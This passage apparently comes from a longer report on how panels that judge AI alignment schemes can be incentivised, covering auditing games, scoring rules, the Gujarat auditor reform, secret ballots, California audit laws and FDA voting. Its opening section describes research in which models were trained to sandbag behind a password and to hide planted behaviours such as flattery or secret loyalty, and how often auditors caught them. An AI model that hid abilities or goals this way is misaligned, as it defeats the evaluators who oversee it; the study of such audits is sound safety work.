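Organisers could also slip in test cases whose answers they already know. For alignment, the closest equivalent of such a *seeded case* is an *auditing game*, in which one team trains a hidden flaw into an AI model and another tries to find it. In an early auditing game, three of four teams found the model's hidden objective.

A game needs some sound models as well as flawed ones, or players can win by calling every model flawed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included both. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. A red team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password, and three that did as well as they could. The rules let the red team add odd behaviors, such as using double negatives or switching languages, which didn't affect the results but could make a model seem to be sandbagging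 when it wasn't. The auditors had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

The auditors classified one model out of five correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, the same number they would have got by flagging all five without examining them.

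Accusing an innocent model corresponds to a false rejection, and the organisers could count these exactly, which nobody can do for the FDA. The count doesn't show that auditors are timid by nature, because the red team was deliberately trying to fool them into both kinds of error. It also can't give a general error rate, because, as Taylor and colleagues caution, they had a single team of auditors and only ten models, including those from a practice game.

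The red team knew which models in the game were innocent because it had built them that way and checked. Organisers can write a plausible alignment scheme with a fatal flaw, but they can't write one that they know would align a superintelligence, which is why they need the panel. So for the most important verdicts, they can use seeded cases to detect false endorsements but not false rejections. Judges who knew that some schemes had planted flaws would have another reason to say no. In a small field, judges may also recognise a planted scheme because they already know most of the real ones.

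Another problem is that success at finding a planted flaw depends heavily on how the organisers made it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, into the same base model in four different ways, producing 56 models. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses at what was wrong with it. Using ordinary conversation, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts.

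With the most effective extra tool, the agent succeeded in 58% of attempts. Its success rate with that tool was between 83% and 87% on models that had learned the behaviour by reading documents about it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations, and almost not at all when the researchers had also trained those models more thoroughly not to confess. Some tools that helped with the easy models made the agent worse at the hard ones. The benchmark can't detect excess suspicion, because every model had a flaw and the agent wasn't penalised for its nine wrong guesses.

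*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes similar audits of models with planted biases about race, gender or age in clinical settings. Success at finding a bias by questioning the model correlated at 0.79 (1 would be perfect) with how often the model put the bias into words. An auditor's score in such a test may therefore depend more on how often the model does this than on the auditor's skill.

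If skill fails to carry over between two versions of the same flaw in the same base model, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a far more capable system that may be hiding things on purpose. These audits also test whether someone can find a fault in a finished model, but alignment judges have to predict what a method will do. A poor record on seeded cases is therefore more informative than a good one, as with short-term forecasts.

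### Waiting for a proof or a refutation

Argument alone can also show whether a judge's verdict was right or wrong. Somebody may find a counterexample to a scheme the panel endorsed, or answer the objection that led the panel to reject one. Such a check needs no dangerous trial, and it can apply directly to powerful systems if the argument does.

Refuting a scheme takes one good counterexample, but vindicating it means ruling all of them out. Suppose half of the bad schemes are eventually refuted in public, and one in ten of the good ones eventually gets a convincing defence. Judges would then be penalised for half of their false endorsements and a tenth of their false rejections. To compensate, organisers could follow Chen and colleagues' formula and multiply the penalties by 2 and 10 respectively. In a lottery, though, the organisers set the chance of a trial themselves. Here they would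 have to guess the chance that each kind of mistake comes to light, and allow for how few people keep working on a scheme after a panel of eminent judges has rejected it.

A proof can also be misleading, because it usually concerns a simplified model of an AI system. If a rejection means "not shown to work", a defence invented five years later doesn't make the rejection wrong. Organisers would have to decide whether the judge could have thought of the defence at the time, and that decision would be prone to hindsight bias.

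### Scoring judges against each other

When no outcome will show which judges were right, organisers can compare the judges' answers with one another. In *Bayesian truth serum*, a method the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, people give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. Answers that prove more common than people predicted score well. If judges predict on average that 10% of their colleagues privately favour a scheme, and 20% do, then favouring it gets a good score. The reasoning is that people treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so anyone who sincerely holds an opinion should expect the group to underestimate how common it is.

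This could help with judges who believe in a scheme but are embarrassed to say so. But it tests whether judges are honest, and honest judges can all be wrong. The proof also requires a large number of people who start from the same assumptions, while alignment researchers are few and don't share the same assumptions.

*Reciprocal scoring* is simpler. Organisers divide forecasters with good track records into separate groups and reward each for predicting the median forecast of another group. If you expect the others to be well informed and conscientious, your best guess at their answer is your best guess at the truth. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on questions whose answers would become known, such as the number of Covid cases or the price of oil a few weeks later. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to receive a Brier score, a score for matching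 a panel of top forecasters, or no score.

On the main measure, the two scored groups were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat the unscored group. On a measure that used each person's whole range of estimates, the group scored reciprocally did slightly worse than the group given Brier scores. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for questions about human extinction, where waiting for the outcome is no use.

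Karger, Monrad and colleagues list several ways reciprocal scoring can go wrong. If forecasters expect the others to give a lazy answer, they score best by giving it too. Friends in different groups can agree on their answers beforehand. A forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't has a reason to ignore that information. Large groups reduce this last problem. If each person has a 10% chance of finding some piece of information, a group of fifty will miss it only 0.5% of the time, but a group of five will miss it 59% of the time. An alignment panel would be closer to five.

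Fear of blame adds a difficulty that couldn't have shown up in their experiment, because its participants were anonymous and nobody would have blamed them for misjudging the oil price. Suppose a judge believes that a scheme has a 0.95 chance of working, but expects the other group's median to be 0.7 because its members are protecting themselves from blame. Reciprocal scoring would then reward the judge for answering 0.7. Organisers could avoid this by comparing judges with knowledgeable outsiders who wouldn't be blamed for a wrong answer, if they can find any. No comparison of this kind can detect an error in the shared evidence, because the error would mislead both the judges and the people they have to match.

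Organisers who can check even a small share of verdicts may do better not to use peer comparison. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares plain spot checks, which ignore agreement between judges when setting pay, with systems that combine spot checks and peer comparison. Under fairly natural conditions, plain spot checking never needs more checks than the combined systems to make honesty the best strategy. This result covers every general-purpose peer system its authors knew of. A panel that can try a tenth of its rejected schemes on contained models should probably score those rejections and pay a flat fee for the rest.

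### What happened in Gujarat

The best field evidence that checks and pay can change certifiers' verdicts comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom the factory chooses and pays. Everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen group of about half of 473 factories.

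In the new system, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to factories and paid them from a central pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of an honest audit. Factories in the old system reported paying about 24,000, which often didn't cover it. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

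Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely put a factory within the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found the same effect when they compared each of these auditors' reports under the two systems, so the change didn't come from hiring more honest people. The factories also began to pollute less, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out.

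Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together and can't say how much each contributed, though some weaker evidence suggests that pay for accuracy had its own effect. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without checks, for instance, auditors could accept a higher fee and still take bribes.

These auditors were too lax, so the experiment doesn't directly test how to correct excess caution. It does offer some reassurance that correcting laxity need not make auditors too strict. Under the old system, auditors understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. The reform raised their readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations relative to the engineers' measurements, so they were still slightly too low. The pay formula also treated readings above the engineers' as inaccurate, but hardly anyone had a motive to exaggerate, so we don't know how well it would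 have deterred exaggeration.

The reform seems most useful for company-funded reviewers of AI models, such as Faculty, whose position is closest to that of the old auditors. Paying reviewers from a central pool and assigning them at random would remove their reason to please the company.

If a panel already fears blame, removing that reason to endorse could make it too strict. In the rating-agency example, taking away the fee of 50 raises the certifier's threshold from 0.49 to 0.99. If the right threshold is 0.9, the certifier goes from far too lax to too strict. Checks on rejections would then have to offset the fear of blame, but they are much harder to arrange in alignment than in Gujarat, where an engineer could repeat a measurement within a couple of weeks using the same equipment.

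### The danger of success bonuses

A bonus for endorsing a scheme that works avoids all these difficulties, because it depends only on schemes that people use. But the bonus works as intended only if organisers can tell a successful scheme from one whose failure hasn't appeared yet.

Suppose they pay the bonus if nothing has gone wrong after two years. Let v be the probability that a bad scheme visibly fails within that time, and assume that later failures cost the judge nothing. As before, a visible failure costs the judge f, and an apparent success brings s plus the bonus b. Endorsing is then in the judge's interest when

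p ≥ 1 − (s + b) / (v × (s + b + f)),

or always, if the right-hand side is below zero. The table uses f = 99 and s = 1.

| Chance that a bad scheme fails before payment (v) | Threshold without a bonus | Threshold with a bonus of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 |

When failures are slow to appear, a judge with no bonus becomes somewhat more lenient, but a judge with the bonus becomes willing to endorse anything. Judges with the bonus may also act like partners in the scheme, for instance by arguing for a generous definition of success or against further tests. Organisers could postpone the payment, but a bonus that arrives in fifteen years won't do much to offset the fear of losing a job next year.

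Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem of untested options by giving a single expert a share of the profit, so that the expert wants whatever the client wants. For an alignment judge, the share would have to include losses. Someone who received 1% of the benefit of a good scheme and bore 1% of the harm of a bad one would have exactly the social threshold. If E is 999 times R, that share is 0.01R for a success and 9.99R for a failure, but nobody has enough wealth to cover 1% of a catastrophe. A judge whose entire wealth is 0.09R can lose only that much, which lowers their threshold from 0.999 to 0.9.

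In cases they can check, organisers could instead follow Gujarat and pay judges for accuracy. A judge would earn as much for correctly predicting that a scheme will fail a contained trial as for correctly predicting that one will pass. This wouldn't offset the blame attached to the certificate, but it would avoid paying judges simply for endorsing a scheme.

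## Anonymity and other protection for judges

Organisers could also try to reduce the blame itself, either by hiding something about the judges or by protecting them from the consequences of a failure. They could hide any of four things, and each kind of secrecy deprives the public of something different.

| What organisers hide | What this protects judges from | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|
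| Who sat on the panel | All personal blame, unless a name leaks | Any way to check that the judges were competent and independent |
| Who voted which way | Being singled out for a yes vote | Each judge's track record |
| The judges' reasons | Ridicule for a bad argument, but not blame for the verdict | The chance to find a mistake before anyone relies on the scheme |
| Conflicts of interest | Suspicion of bias, but not blame for being wrong | What they need to discount a biased judge |

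Organisers can publish a panel's reasons without saying who wrote them, so others can still criticise the most useful part of the verdict. This would only partly work in alignment, because the best-known researchers have favourite arguments that their colleagues would recognise. Hiding the identity of the whole panel seems hardest to defend, because a legislature could hardly lift a ban on superintelligence based on the word of people it refused to name.

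### What a secret ballot changes

If the FDA's advisers had voted on Posicor by secret ballot, newspapers could have blamed only the committee as a whole, so voting no would not have protected any adviser from blame.

A secret ballot removes the reason a large panel can be more cautious than its members. If every member suffers the blame K after a failure, however they voted, nobody gains by leaving the yes votes to the others, and each judge has the same threshold as when deciding alone. In the earlier example with K = 2, all the judges could then vote according to their reading of the evidence, and a panel of 25 would correctly endorse the scheme 98% of the time instead of 1%. A unanimity rule also removes the incentive to hide behind colleagues, but unlike a secret ballot, it gives every judge a veto.

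The ballot may not stay secret after a failure, because every judge who voted no has a reason to say so, and observers can infer that the judges who stay silent voted yes. Organisers can prevent this with a ballot that leaves judges unable to prove how they voted. If 13 of 25 judges voted yes and 18 later claim to have voted no, at least six are lying, but nobody can tell which ones.

Secrecy helps less when a judge cares only about reputation, because it reduces credit along with blame. Suppose a judge loses 99 from a visible failure and gains 1 from a visible success. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that anyone learns how the judge voted, the expected loss and gain both fall to a tenth, so the judge still has to be 99% sure a solution works before endorsing it. But any other motive now counts for much more relative to reputation.

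| Judge's other motive | Threshold with a public vote | Threshold with a vote that has a one-in-ten chance of leaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Values the success of an endorsed scheme at 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Receives a fee of 5 for endorsing | 0.94 | 0.49 |

Secrecy helps when judges are conscientious but does harm when someone is paying them. A developer would have to pay 50 to lower the threshold to 0.49 with a public vote, ten times as much as with a secret one.

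Anonymity may also reduce judges' effort. Judging an alignment scheme properly could take weeks, and judges have less reason to put in the time if nobody can identify their work. In Holmström's original model of career concerns, people work harder when their employer sees more of what they do.

### What theory and a laboratory test suggest

Publicity can distort verdicts even if nobody faces extra blame for endorsing. In 2005 the economist Andrea Prat distinguished between showing the public an expert's decision and showing it the outcome. Showing the outcome gives experts a reason to decide well, but showing only the decision can backfire, because experts then do whatever people expect a clever expert to do. When a panel rejects a scheme, the decision is normally all anyone sees.

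In Gilat Levy's 2007 model, committee members know how able they are but can't talk to each other. Levy finds that secrecy favours the status quo. According to *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016), publicity can curb biased members in models of this kind, but with some loss of information.

Their own model, published in a journal in 2018, has the opposite result. Two judges must both vote yes to endorse a scheme. Each judge is either highly able and always right about the scheme, or less able and right more often than not. Each knows their own ability. The judges hold a straw poll, tell each other how able they are, and then vote. Everyone later learns the truth about the scheme, whatever the panel decided, and each judge wants only to look able.

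If outsiders see only the panel's decision, the judges share a single reputation, so they are honest with each other and follow whoever is better informed. If outsiders also see the discussion and the votes, less able judges claim to be highly able. They stick to their straw-poll vote even when a colleague has convinced them it is wrong, because a highly able judge would never need to switch.

Suppose half of all judges are highly able and always right, and the rest are right 70% of the time, so judges are right 85% of the time on average. When two judges give their opinions in public, a bad scheme passes only if both are wrong, and a good one fails if either is wrong.

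| Predicted error | In secret | In public |
|---|---|---|
| False endorsement, if the scheme doesn't work | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| False rejection, if the scheme works | 7.5% | 27.8% |

If half of the schemes work, publicity doubles the overall error rate from 7.5% to 15%. But it replaces some false endorsements with false rejections, so it does less harm in total if a false endorsement is more than about 3.9 times as bad as a false rejection. Fehrler and Hughes note that publicity could therefore suit someone who mainly fears a wrong change to the status quo. Judges endorse less in public because both have to say yes and neither will act on what the other knows, not because their judgment improves.

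Fehrler and Hughes then tested the model in a laboratory, with volunteers playing the committee members and the outsiders who assessed them. Committees made more wrong decisions in public than in secret, as predicted. Highly able members voted in line with their own information 98.2% of the time, so most of the difference must have come from the less able ones. Members were more honest in public than the model predicted, perhaps because some people dislike lying even when they would gain from it.

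The most useful result for a panel's organisers came from an intermediate treatment, in which outsiders saw how each member voted but not the discussion. The model predicts that these committees will do as well as fully secret ones, but their error rates were very similar to those of committees whose discussions were public. If judges of alignment schemes behaved the same way, keeping their discussion secret would achieve little as long as their individual votes were public. The experiment can't show how people vote when only an endorsement puts their reputation at risk, because outsiders always learned the truth.

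### Central banks and signed peer review

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, offers evidence from a real panel. Until 1993 it published its members' votes but not transcripts of their discussions. It then agreed to release transcripts with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members became less willing after that to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Fehrler and Hughes point out that other researchers used the same data to support a different theory, so it is unclear why members became less willing to disagree.

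Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat applied machine learning to the transcripts. The discussions became more scripted, and younger members, who had more of their careers ahead of them, started to speak more like the chairman. In the version published in 2018, they also found that inexperienced members came to meetings better prepared, and concluded that this benefit probably outweighed the conformity. The committee's votes were public throughout, so the change shows the effect of publishing the discussion, not of naming voters. Alan Greenspan, the chairman at the time, worried that members would move their honest exchanges to unrecorded private meetings beforehand.

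Scientific journals have run randomised trials of naming reviewers. In 1999 Susan van Rooyen and colleagues reported a trial at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, in which some reviewers would be named to the authors whose papers they reviewed. Naming reviewers had no important effect on the quality of their reviews or on their recommendations, but 35% of those who would be named declined to take part, compared with 23% of those who would stay anonymous. In 2000 Elizabeth Walsh and colleagues reported a trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry* in which signed reviews were somewhat better and more polite than unsigned ones, and signers were more likely to recommend publication.

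Naming reviewers either made them more lenient or didn't change their verdicts. Fear of blame for a false endorsement would have made them stricter. A journal reviewer has more to fear from a rejected author, who may review the reviewer's next paper or grant application, than from readers of a flawed article. Alignment judges could face both kinds of pressure, since they work in a small field alongside the people whose schemes they assess. Hiding their votes from proposers would make it easier to reject a scheme, and hiding them from the public would make it easier to endorse one, but organisers can't easily do one without the other.

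### Naming the judges but not their leanings

*Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) studies a form of secrecy that leaves every verdict signed and hides only which judge has which bias. In its model, each judge has a *leaning*, such as a tie to a company that wants a particular answer. An auditor knows the leanings and announces in advance how much the panel will publish about them. The judges then file sealed verdicts under their own names and can't change them. The auditor then publishes nothing about the leanings, each judge's leaning by name, or only the number of judges who lean each way. Finally, everyone learns the truth, and the public revises its opinion of each judge's ability.

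A judge whose evidence conflicts with their leaning has to choose between them. Going against the leaning harms the judge privately, perhaps by angering a sponsor, but it may improve their reputation. When judges almost never go against their leanings and the panel is very large, the expected gain in reputation from doing so is smallest if the panel names each judge's leaning. It is four times as large if the panel hides the leanings and five times as large if it publishes only the count.

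Naming biased judges gives them the weakest incentive to be honest. To see why, suppose half of the judges are highly able and read evidence correctly 80% of the time, while the rest do so 60% of the time. The judges don't know which kind they are, so each expects to read the evidence correctly 70% of the time. When their evidence conflicts with their leaning, they follow the evidence in one case out of ten.

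If the leanings are public, a judge who goes against theirs has clearly relied on evidence. The public's belief that this judge is highly able rises from 0.50 to 0.57 if the verdict is right, and falls to 0.33 if it is wrong. The expected value is still 0.50 (0.7 × 0.571 + 0.3 × 0.333). A judge who follows their leaning expects to end up at 0.498, so honesty improves a judge's expected standing by only about 0.002. The public hardly penalises a judge for an error that matches their leaning, because it assumes that they would have given the same verdict whatever their ability.

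If the leanings are hidden, the public cannot apply this excuse. A right verdict takes a judge to 0.51 and a wrong one to 0.49. Following the evidence makes a right verdict 40 percentage points more likely, so a judge gains 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.008, by being honest. This is nearly four times the gain with public leanings, and the ratio approaches four as honesty becomes rarer.

Publishing the number of judges who lean towards endorsing a scheme lets outsiders check the verdicts against the leanings without giving any one judge an excuse. If 50 judges out of 100 lean towards endorsing and 53 endorse, at least three must have gone against their leaning. The public can't tell which ones, so it has to consider that any judge who endorsed may have done so. In a large panel, publishing the count rewards honesty more than hiding the leanings does, but in a small panel it reveals too much about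 individual leanings. The table uses Lukyanov and Salakhov's formula, with the gain from hidden leanings set at 4.

| Judges | Leanings named | Leanings hidden | Only the count published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 25 | 1 | 4 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 4.9 |

Disclosing the count gives judges better incentives than hiding their leanings only on panels of ten or more. A typical prize panel is smaller, so it would do better to hide the leanings, at least as far as incentives go. These figures all apply to a panel on which honesty is rare. If every judge always followed the evidence, the three policies would reward them equally.

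Outsiders also learn more when they know the count than when the leanings are hidden. Suppose the scheme in the example had an even chance of working beforehand. With hidden leanings, 53 endorsements out of 100 would put the odds that it works at only about 1.6 to 1. Knowing that just 50 judges leaned toward endorsing raises the odds to about 14 to 1. Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that, as long as judges behave the same way, also knowing which way each judge leans would not change these odds.

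The odds of 14 to 1 hold only if the judges' evidence is independent, which is unrealistic when they read the same experiments. If the evidence they share is wrong 30% of the time, no number of honest judges can raise the odds above 7 to 3.

Lukyanov and Salakhov also describe conditions in which judges just report their leanings if their reports are named or hidden, but publishing only the count can sustain some honesty. These conditions are narrow, because with judges who are right 70% of the time, a combined measure of how much they care about reputation and how easily they can go against their leanings has to lie between 0.80 and 0.84. Even then, the proof guarantees some honesty only in panels of more than 40 judges, and it remains possible that every judge just reports their leaning.

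### Whether this could work in alignment

Lukyanov and Salakhov acknowledge that publishing only a count can't restore anonymity if outsiders can already work out everyone's leaning from public information. In alignment, they often can. Yudkowsky and Christiano have each argued in public for years about which approaches could work. A reader of their posts could predict how they would lean on most schemes, so hiding their leanings on a form would achieve nothing.

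Financial ties are better suited to anonymous disclosure, because an auditor can verify them and colleagues may not know about them. For example, a panel could publish how many of its judges hold shares in AI companies without naming those judges. Organisers could also recruit judges from neighbouring fields, such as computer security, who haven't taken a public position on alignment. These judges would know less about the subject, and the auditor might not know their leanings either.

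The other main assumption is that everyone eventually learns the truth about each verdict. That doesn't happen if a panel rejects a scheme and nobody uses it. Lukyanov and Salakhov find that if the truth never comes out, then near the point where nobody is honest, neither naming nor hiding the leanings gives judges an incentive to follow the evidence. Publishing the count still does, because each judge's verdict can be partly checked against the others. In a very large panel, this incentive is three-quarters as strong as the one from hiding the leanings when the truth is known. In a panel of five, it is about three-eighths as strong. They prove this only for a small move away from complete dishonesty, and don't show that judges would settle into reporting truthfully.

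Neither version includes the blame asymmetry. In the model, the public treats a wrong endorsement and a wrong rejection alike, and when the truth comes out, it comes out for both. But alignment judges would still sign their verdicts, and only their endorsements are likely to be tested. The method could reduce bias towards a sponsor or a favourite theory, but it wouldn't make judges who fear blame more willing to endorse a solution.

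### Protection without secrecy

A panel can publish its members' names but issue a collective verdict, without publishing individual votes or dissents. The Court of Justice of the European Union works this way. Its judges serve renewable six-year terms and depend on governments for reappointment, so a judge who dissented publicly could lose the job. On an alignment panel, a collective verdict would have the same effect as a secret ballot, since a judge who opposed the scheme would share the blame if it failed. The public couldn't tell a thirteen-to-twelve verdict from a unanimous one, but the panel could fix this by publishing the totals without names.

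Organisers can also offer an *indemnity*, a promise to pay a judge's legal costs and any damages. It does not protect the judge's reputation, and it would not have kept the L'Aquila scientists from being sentenced to prison. If legal costs make up 20 of the 99 that a judge stands to lose from a failure, removing them lowers the judge's threshold only from 0.99 to 79/80, or about 0.988. An indemnity could still matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to serve, because a single lawsuit could ruin them.

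*Legal immunity* stops a lawsuit from succeeding. In the United States, the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 protects doctors who review their colleagues' work from most claims for damages if they reasonably believed that their action would improve care, made a reasonable effort to find out the facts, and followed a fair procedure. Reviewers who meet these conditions are protected even if their decision was wrong. Congress was mainly protecting reviewers who restricted a colleague's right to practise, whereas an alignment judge would more often need protection after endorsing a solution.

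### What California's new laws protect

In 2025 the law firm Pillsbury wrote that the original version of California's Senate Bill 813 would have given developers a "certification shield", a defence against certain lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their systems. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), under an early version courts would have presumed, unless shown otherwise, that a developer with a certified system had taken reasonable care. That would have made a certificate more valuable to developers and given them more reason to seek a lenient certifier.

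The governor signed a much weaker bill on 9 September 2026. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit of a system to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The law doesn't require developers to be audited. A state agency must set criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". These organizations may accept fees at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove one, taking into account conduct that casts doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence.

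The law gives these auditors no immunity, so other laws determine their liability. Californian courts have held certifiers responsible before. In 1969 an appeal court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. It is uncertain whether a court would extend that reasoning to an AI audit.

The governor signed Assembly Bill 1405 on the same day. From 2029, only registered auditors may check whether AI systems have the internal controls that state law requires, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor must give the client a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the rules, list any important gaps in the evidence, and keep the records for at least ten years. Anyone can report misconduct to the state, which can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case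 to the Attorney General. The auditor first gets a chance to contest the removal or correct the problem.

AB 1405 has no immunity clause either, and no clause on damages. It makes auditors easier to trace, but an auditor can be a company, so the signature needn't identify any individual. Its rules cover how auditors work and whether they are independent, so an auditor doesn't break them merely because a system later fails. Those are sensible grounds for blame, although these audits check compliance with state law and not whether an alignment scheme works.

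Other proposals are meant to protect evaluators from developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes one from Anthropic, under which evaluators would have to publish their reviews, including any disagreement with the developer's main claims. They would face few limits beyond confidentiality on what they could say. This would make it easier for them to reject a claim, but it would also make their endorsements public without protecting them from blame if one proved wrong.

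### Careless and captured judges

Any protection strong enough to reassure an honest judge also protects one who didn't read the submission or who hopes for a job with the developer. US auditors gave fewer warnings after Congress reduced their liability. The danger is greatest when a judge already has a reason to endorse. In the rating-agency example, a certifier paid a fee of 50 has an endorsement threshold of 0.49. If immunity also cuts the loss from a failure from 99 to 60, the threshold falls to (60 − 50) / 61, or about 0.16.

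A good-faith condition denies immunity to judges who lie, but still protects honest judges who are careless. The rules for medical reviewers also require a reasonable effort to find the facts. An alignment panel could set similar conditions for immunity, such as disclosing every financial tie and writing down reasons and main doubts before the verdict. These notes would also help a judge answer investigators who judge with hindsight, which is one reason to keep full records even if the panel publishes very little.

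How much protection judges should get also depends on what their certificate allows. If protection cuts a judge's loss for a failed endorsement from 99 to 9, the judge's threshold for endorsing falls from 0.99 to 0.9, which would be right for a prize with a social threshold of 0.9. But the same protection would make a panel more dangerous if it decides whether to lift a ban.

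## Giving verdicts in stages

A panel can stagger its verdicts in two ways. Its judges can vote one after another instead of all at once, which changes how much they copy each other. The panel can also grant its certificate in steps, each covering more than the one before, which changes how much the judges have to endorse at one time. The FDA has tried both, and its experience supports steps much more strongly than voting in turn.

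### Why judges copy earlier votes

Judges who vote in turn can learn from earlier votes. But if a judge just follows those votes, the panel never learns how that judge read the evidence. Economists call this *herding*, and Abhijit Banerjee showed in 1992 that even perfectly rational people can do it.

A small amount of caution makes a herd more likely to reject than to endorse. Suppose a scheme has an even chance of working, each judge independently has a 70% chance of reading the evidence correctly, and judges vote yes only if they think the scheme is at least 58% likely to work. If the first judge's reading is unfavourable, that judge votes no. Even if the second judge's reading is favourable, the two readings cancel out and put the scheme's chance of working back at 50%, so the second judge also votes no. The third judge knows that the second would have voted no either way, so learns nothing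 from that vote and is in the same position as the second, as is every later judge. A single no at the start therefore produces a unanimous rejection, whereas a herd in favour needs two yes votes in a row.

With 25 judges voting in turn, this panel would reject a working scheme about 38% of the time, compared with less than 2% if they all voted at once, each following their own reading. Voting in turn also raises the chance of endorsing a bad scheme from under 2% to about 11%.

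Blame gives judges another reason to vote no after a colleague has done so. Once a respected colleague has voted against a scheme, a judge who votes for it can't later claim that nobody could have seen the problem. Late voters can also see when a scheme has enough support to pass without them. The first judge to vote can't use earlier votes to avoid blame. When the chairman of an FDA committee asked a Dr Katona to vote first on the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, Katona replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question" (quoted in Newham and Midjord, 2021, *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*).

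### The FDA's switch to voting at once

Until July 2007, members of FDA advisory committees usually voted aloud in turn, explaining their votes as they went. From August they voted simultaneously, first by a show of hands and a few months later with electronic buttons, as *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* describes. They gave their reasons after everyone had voted.

The FDA gave its reasons in *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008). It worried that a run of similar votes would influence later voters, perhaps without their noticing, and that remarks made during the voting could change what the question meant. It decided against secret ballots because the public should know which expert held which opinion. The reform stopped members from copying each other, but they were just as exposed to blame as before because their votes stayed on the record.

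*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares committee meetings before and after the change. It covers 563 meetings about drugs and medical devices, held between 1999 and 2016. The later outcomes in the table cover only drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved. A *boxed warning* is the most serious safety warning on a US drug label.

| | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
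|---|---|---|
| Votes that were unanimous | 45% | 26% |
| New drugs the committee recommended | 67% (78 of 116) | 72% (155 of 215) |
| Drugs later withdrawn over safety or efficacy | 8.6% (6 of 70) | 3.4% (5 of 145) |
| Drugs approved without a boxed warning that later got one | 33% (14 of 43) | 9% (6 of 68) |
| Drugs approved with a boxed warning that later got a stronger one | 22% (6 of 27) | 18% (14 of 77) |

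After adjustment for differences between the meetings, unanimity fell less, from 44.5% to 32.1%. The small rise in recommendations could easily be due to chance, but it counts against the idea that committees avoided bad drugs after 2007 simply by rejecting more of them.

The researchers think the main benefit came from better discussion. A member who has to vote without seeing colleagues' votes needs to find out what those colleagues know beforehand. The researchers used software that places words with similar meanings close together to measure how widely each meeting's vocabulary was spread, and found that discussions were broader after the change. The share of all questions that members put to each other by name also rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and quieter members did more of the talking. The broader discussion statistically accounted for just over half of the fall in unanimous votes.

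All the committees switched in the same month, so the researchers had no comparison group. The results were similar in meetings held within three years of the change, and in meetings where most members had served both before and after it. But the researchers can't rule out the effects of other changes during that period. The FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules, and in September 2007 Congress gave it new powers over the safety of drugs already on sale.

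Problems with the later drugs had also had less time to emerge. Once the researchers allowed for this, the fall in new boxed warnings remained clear, but the fall in withdrawals could have been chance, which is unsurprising with only 11 withdrawals in total. The estimate for stronger warnings was a rise rather than a fall, but it was far too imprecise to mean much.

New boxed warnings may also have fallen because more drugs had one from the start. By the table's figures, 39% of the earlier drugs did, compared with 53% of the later ones. The committees may have become better at spotting dangers, or the FDA may have become quicker to print warnings. The study couldn't count good drugs that committees rejected.

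### Was it herding or poor discussion?

Newham and Midjord explain the same change by herding. They analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014, and found that 48% of questions ended in a unanimous vote when members voted in turn, compared with 29% when they voted at the same time. They then fitted a model in which some members rely only on their own reading of the evidence, while others also weigh the votes before theirs. About half the members seemed to weigh earlier votes (55% of temporary members and 38% of regular ones). The average member needed to be 58% sure before voting yes, the threshold used in the example above.

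Members who are willing to follow others don't often change their votes, because they usually agree with their colleagues anyway. Newham and Midjord estimate that about 9% of the votes cast in turn differed from how the member would have voted alone. Herding still raised the share of unanimous votes from 28.5% to 42.6% in their simulations of questions where a favourable answer was 80% likely beforehand.

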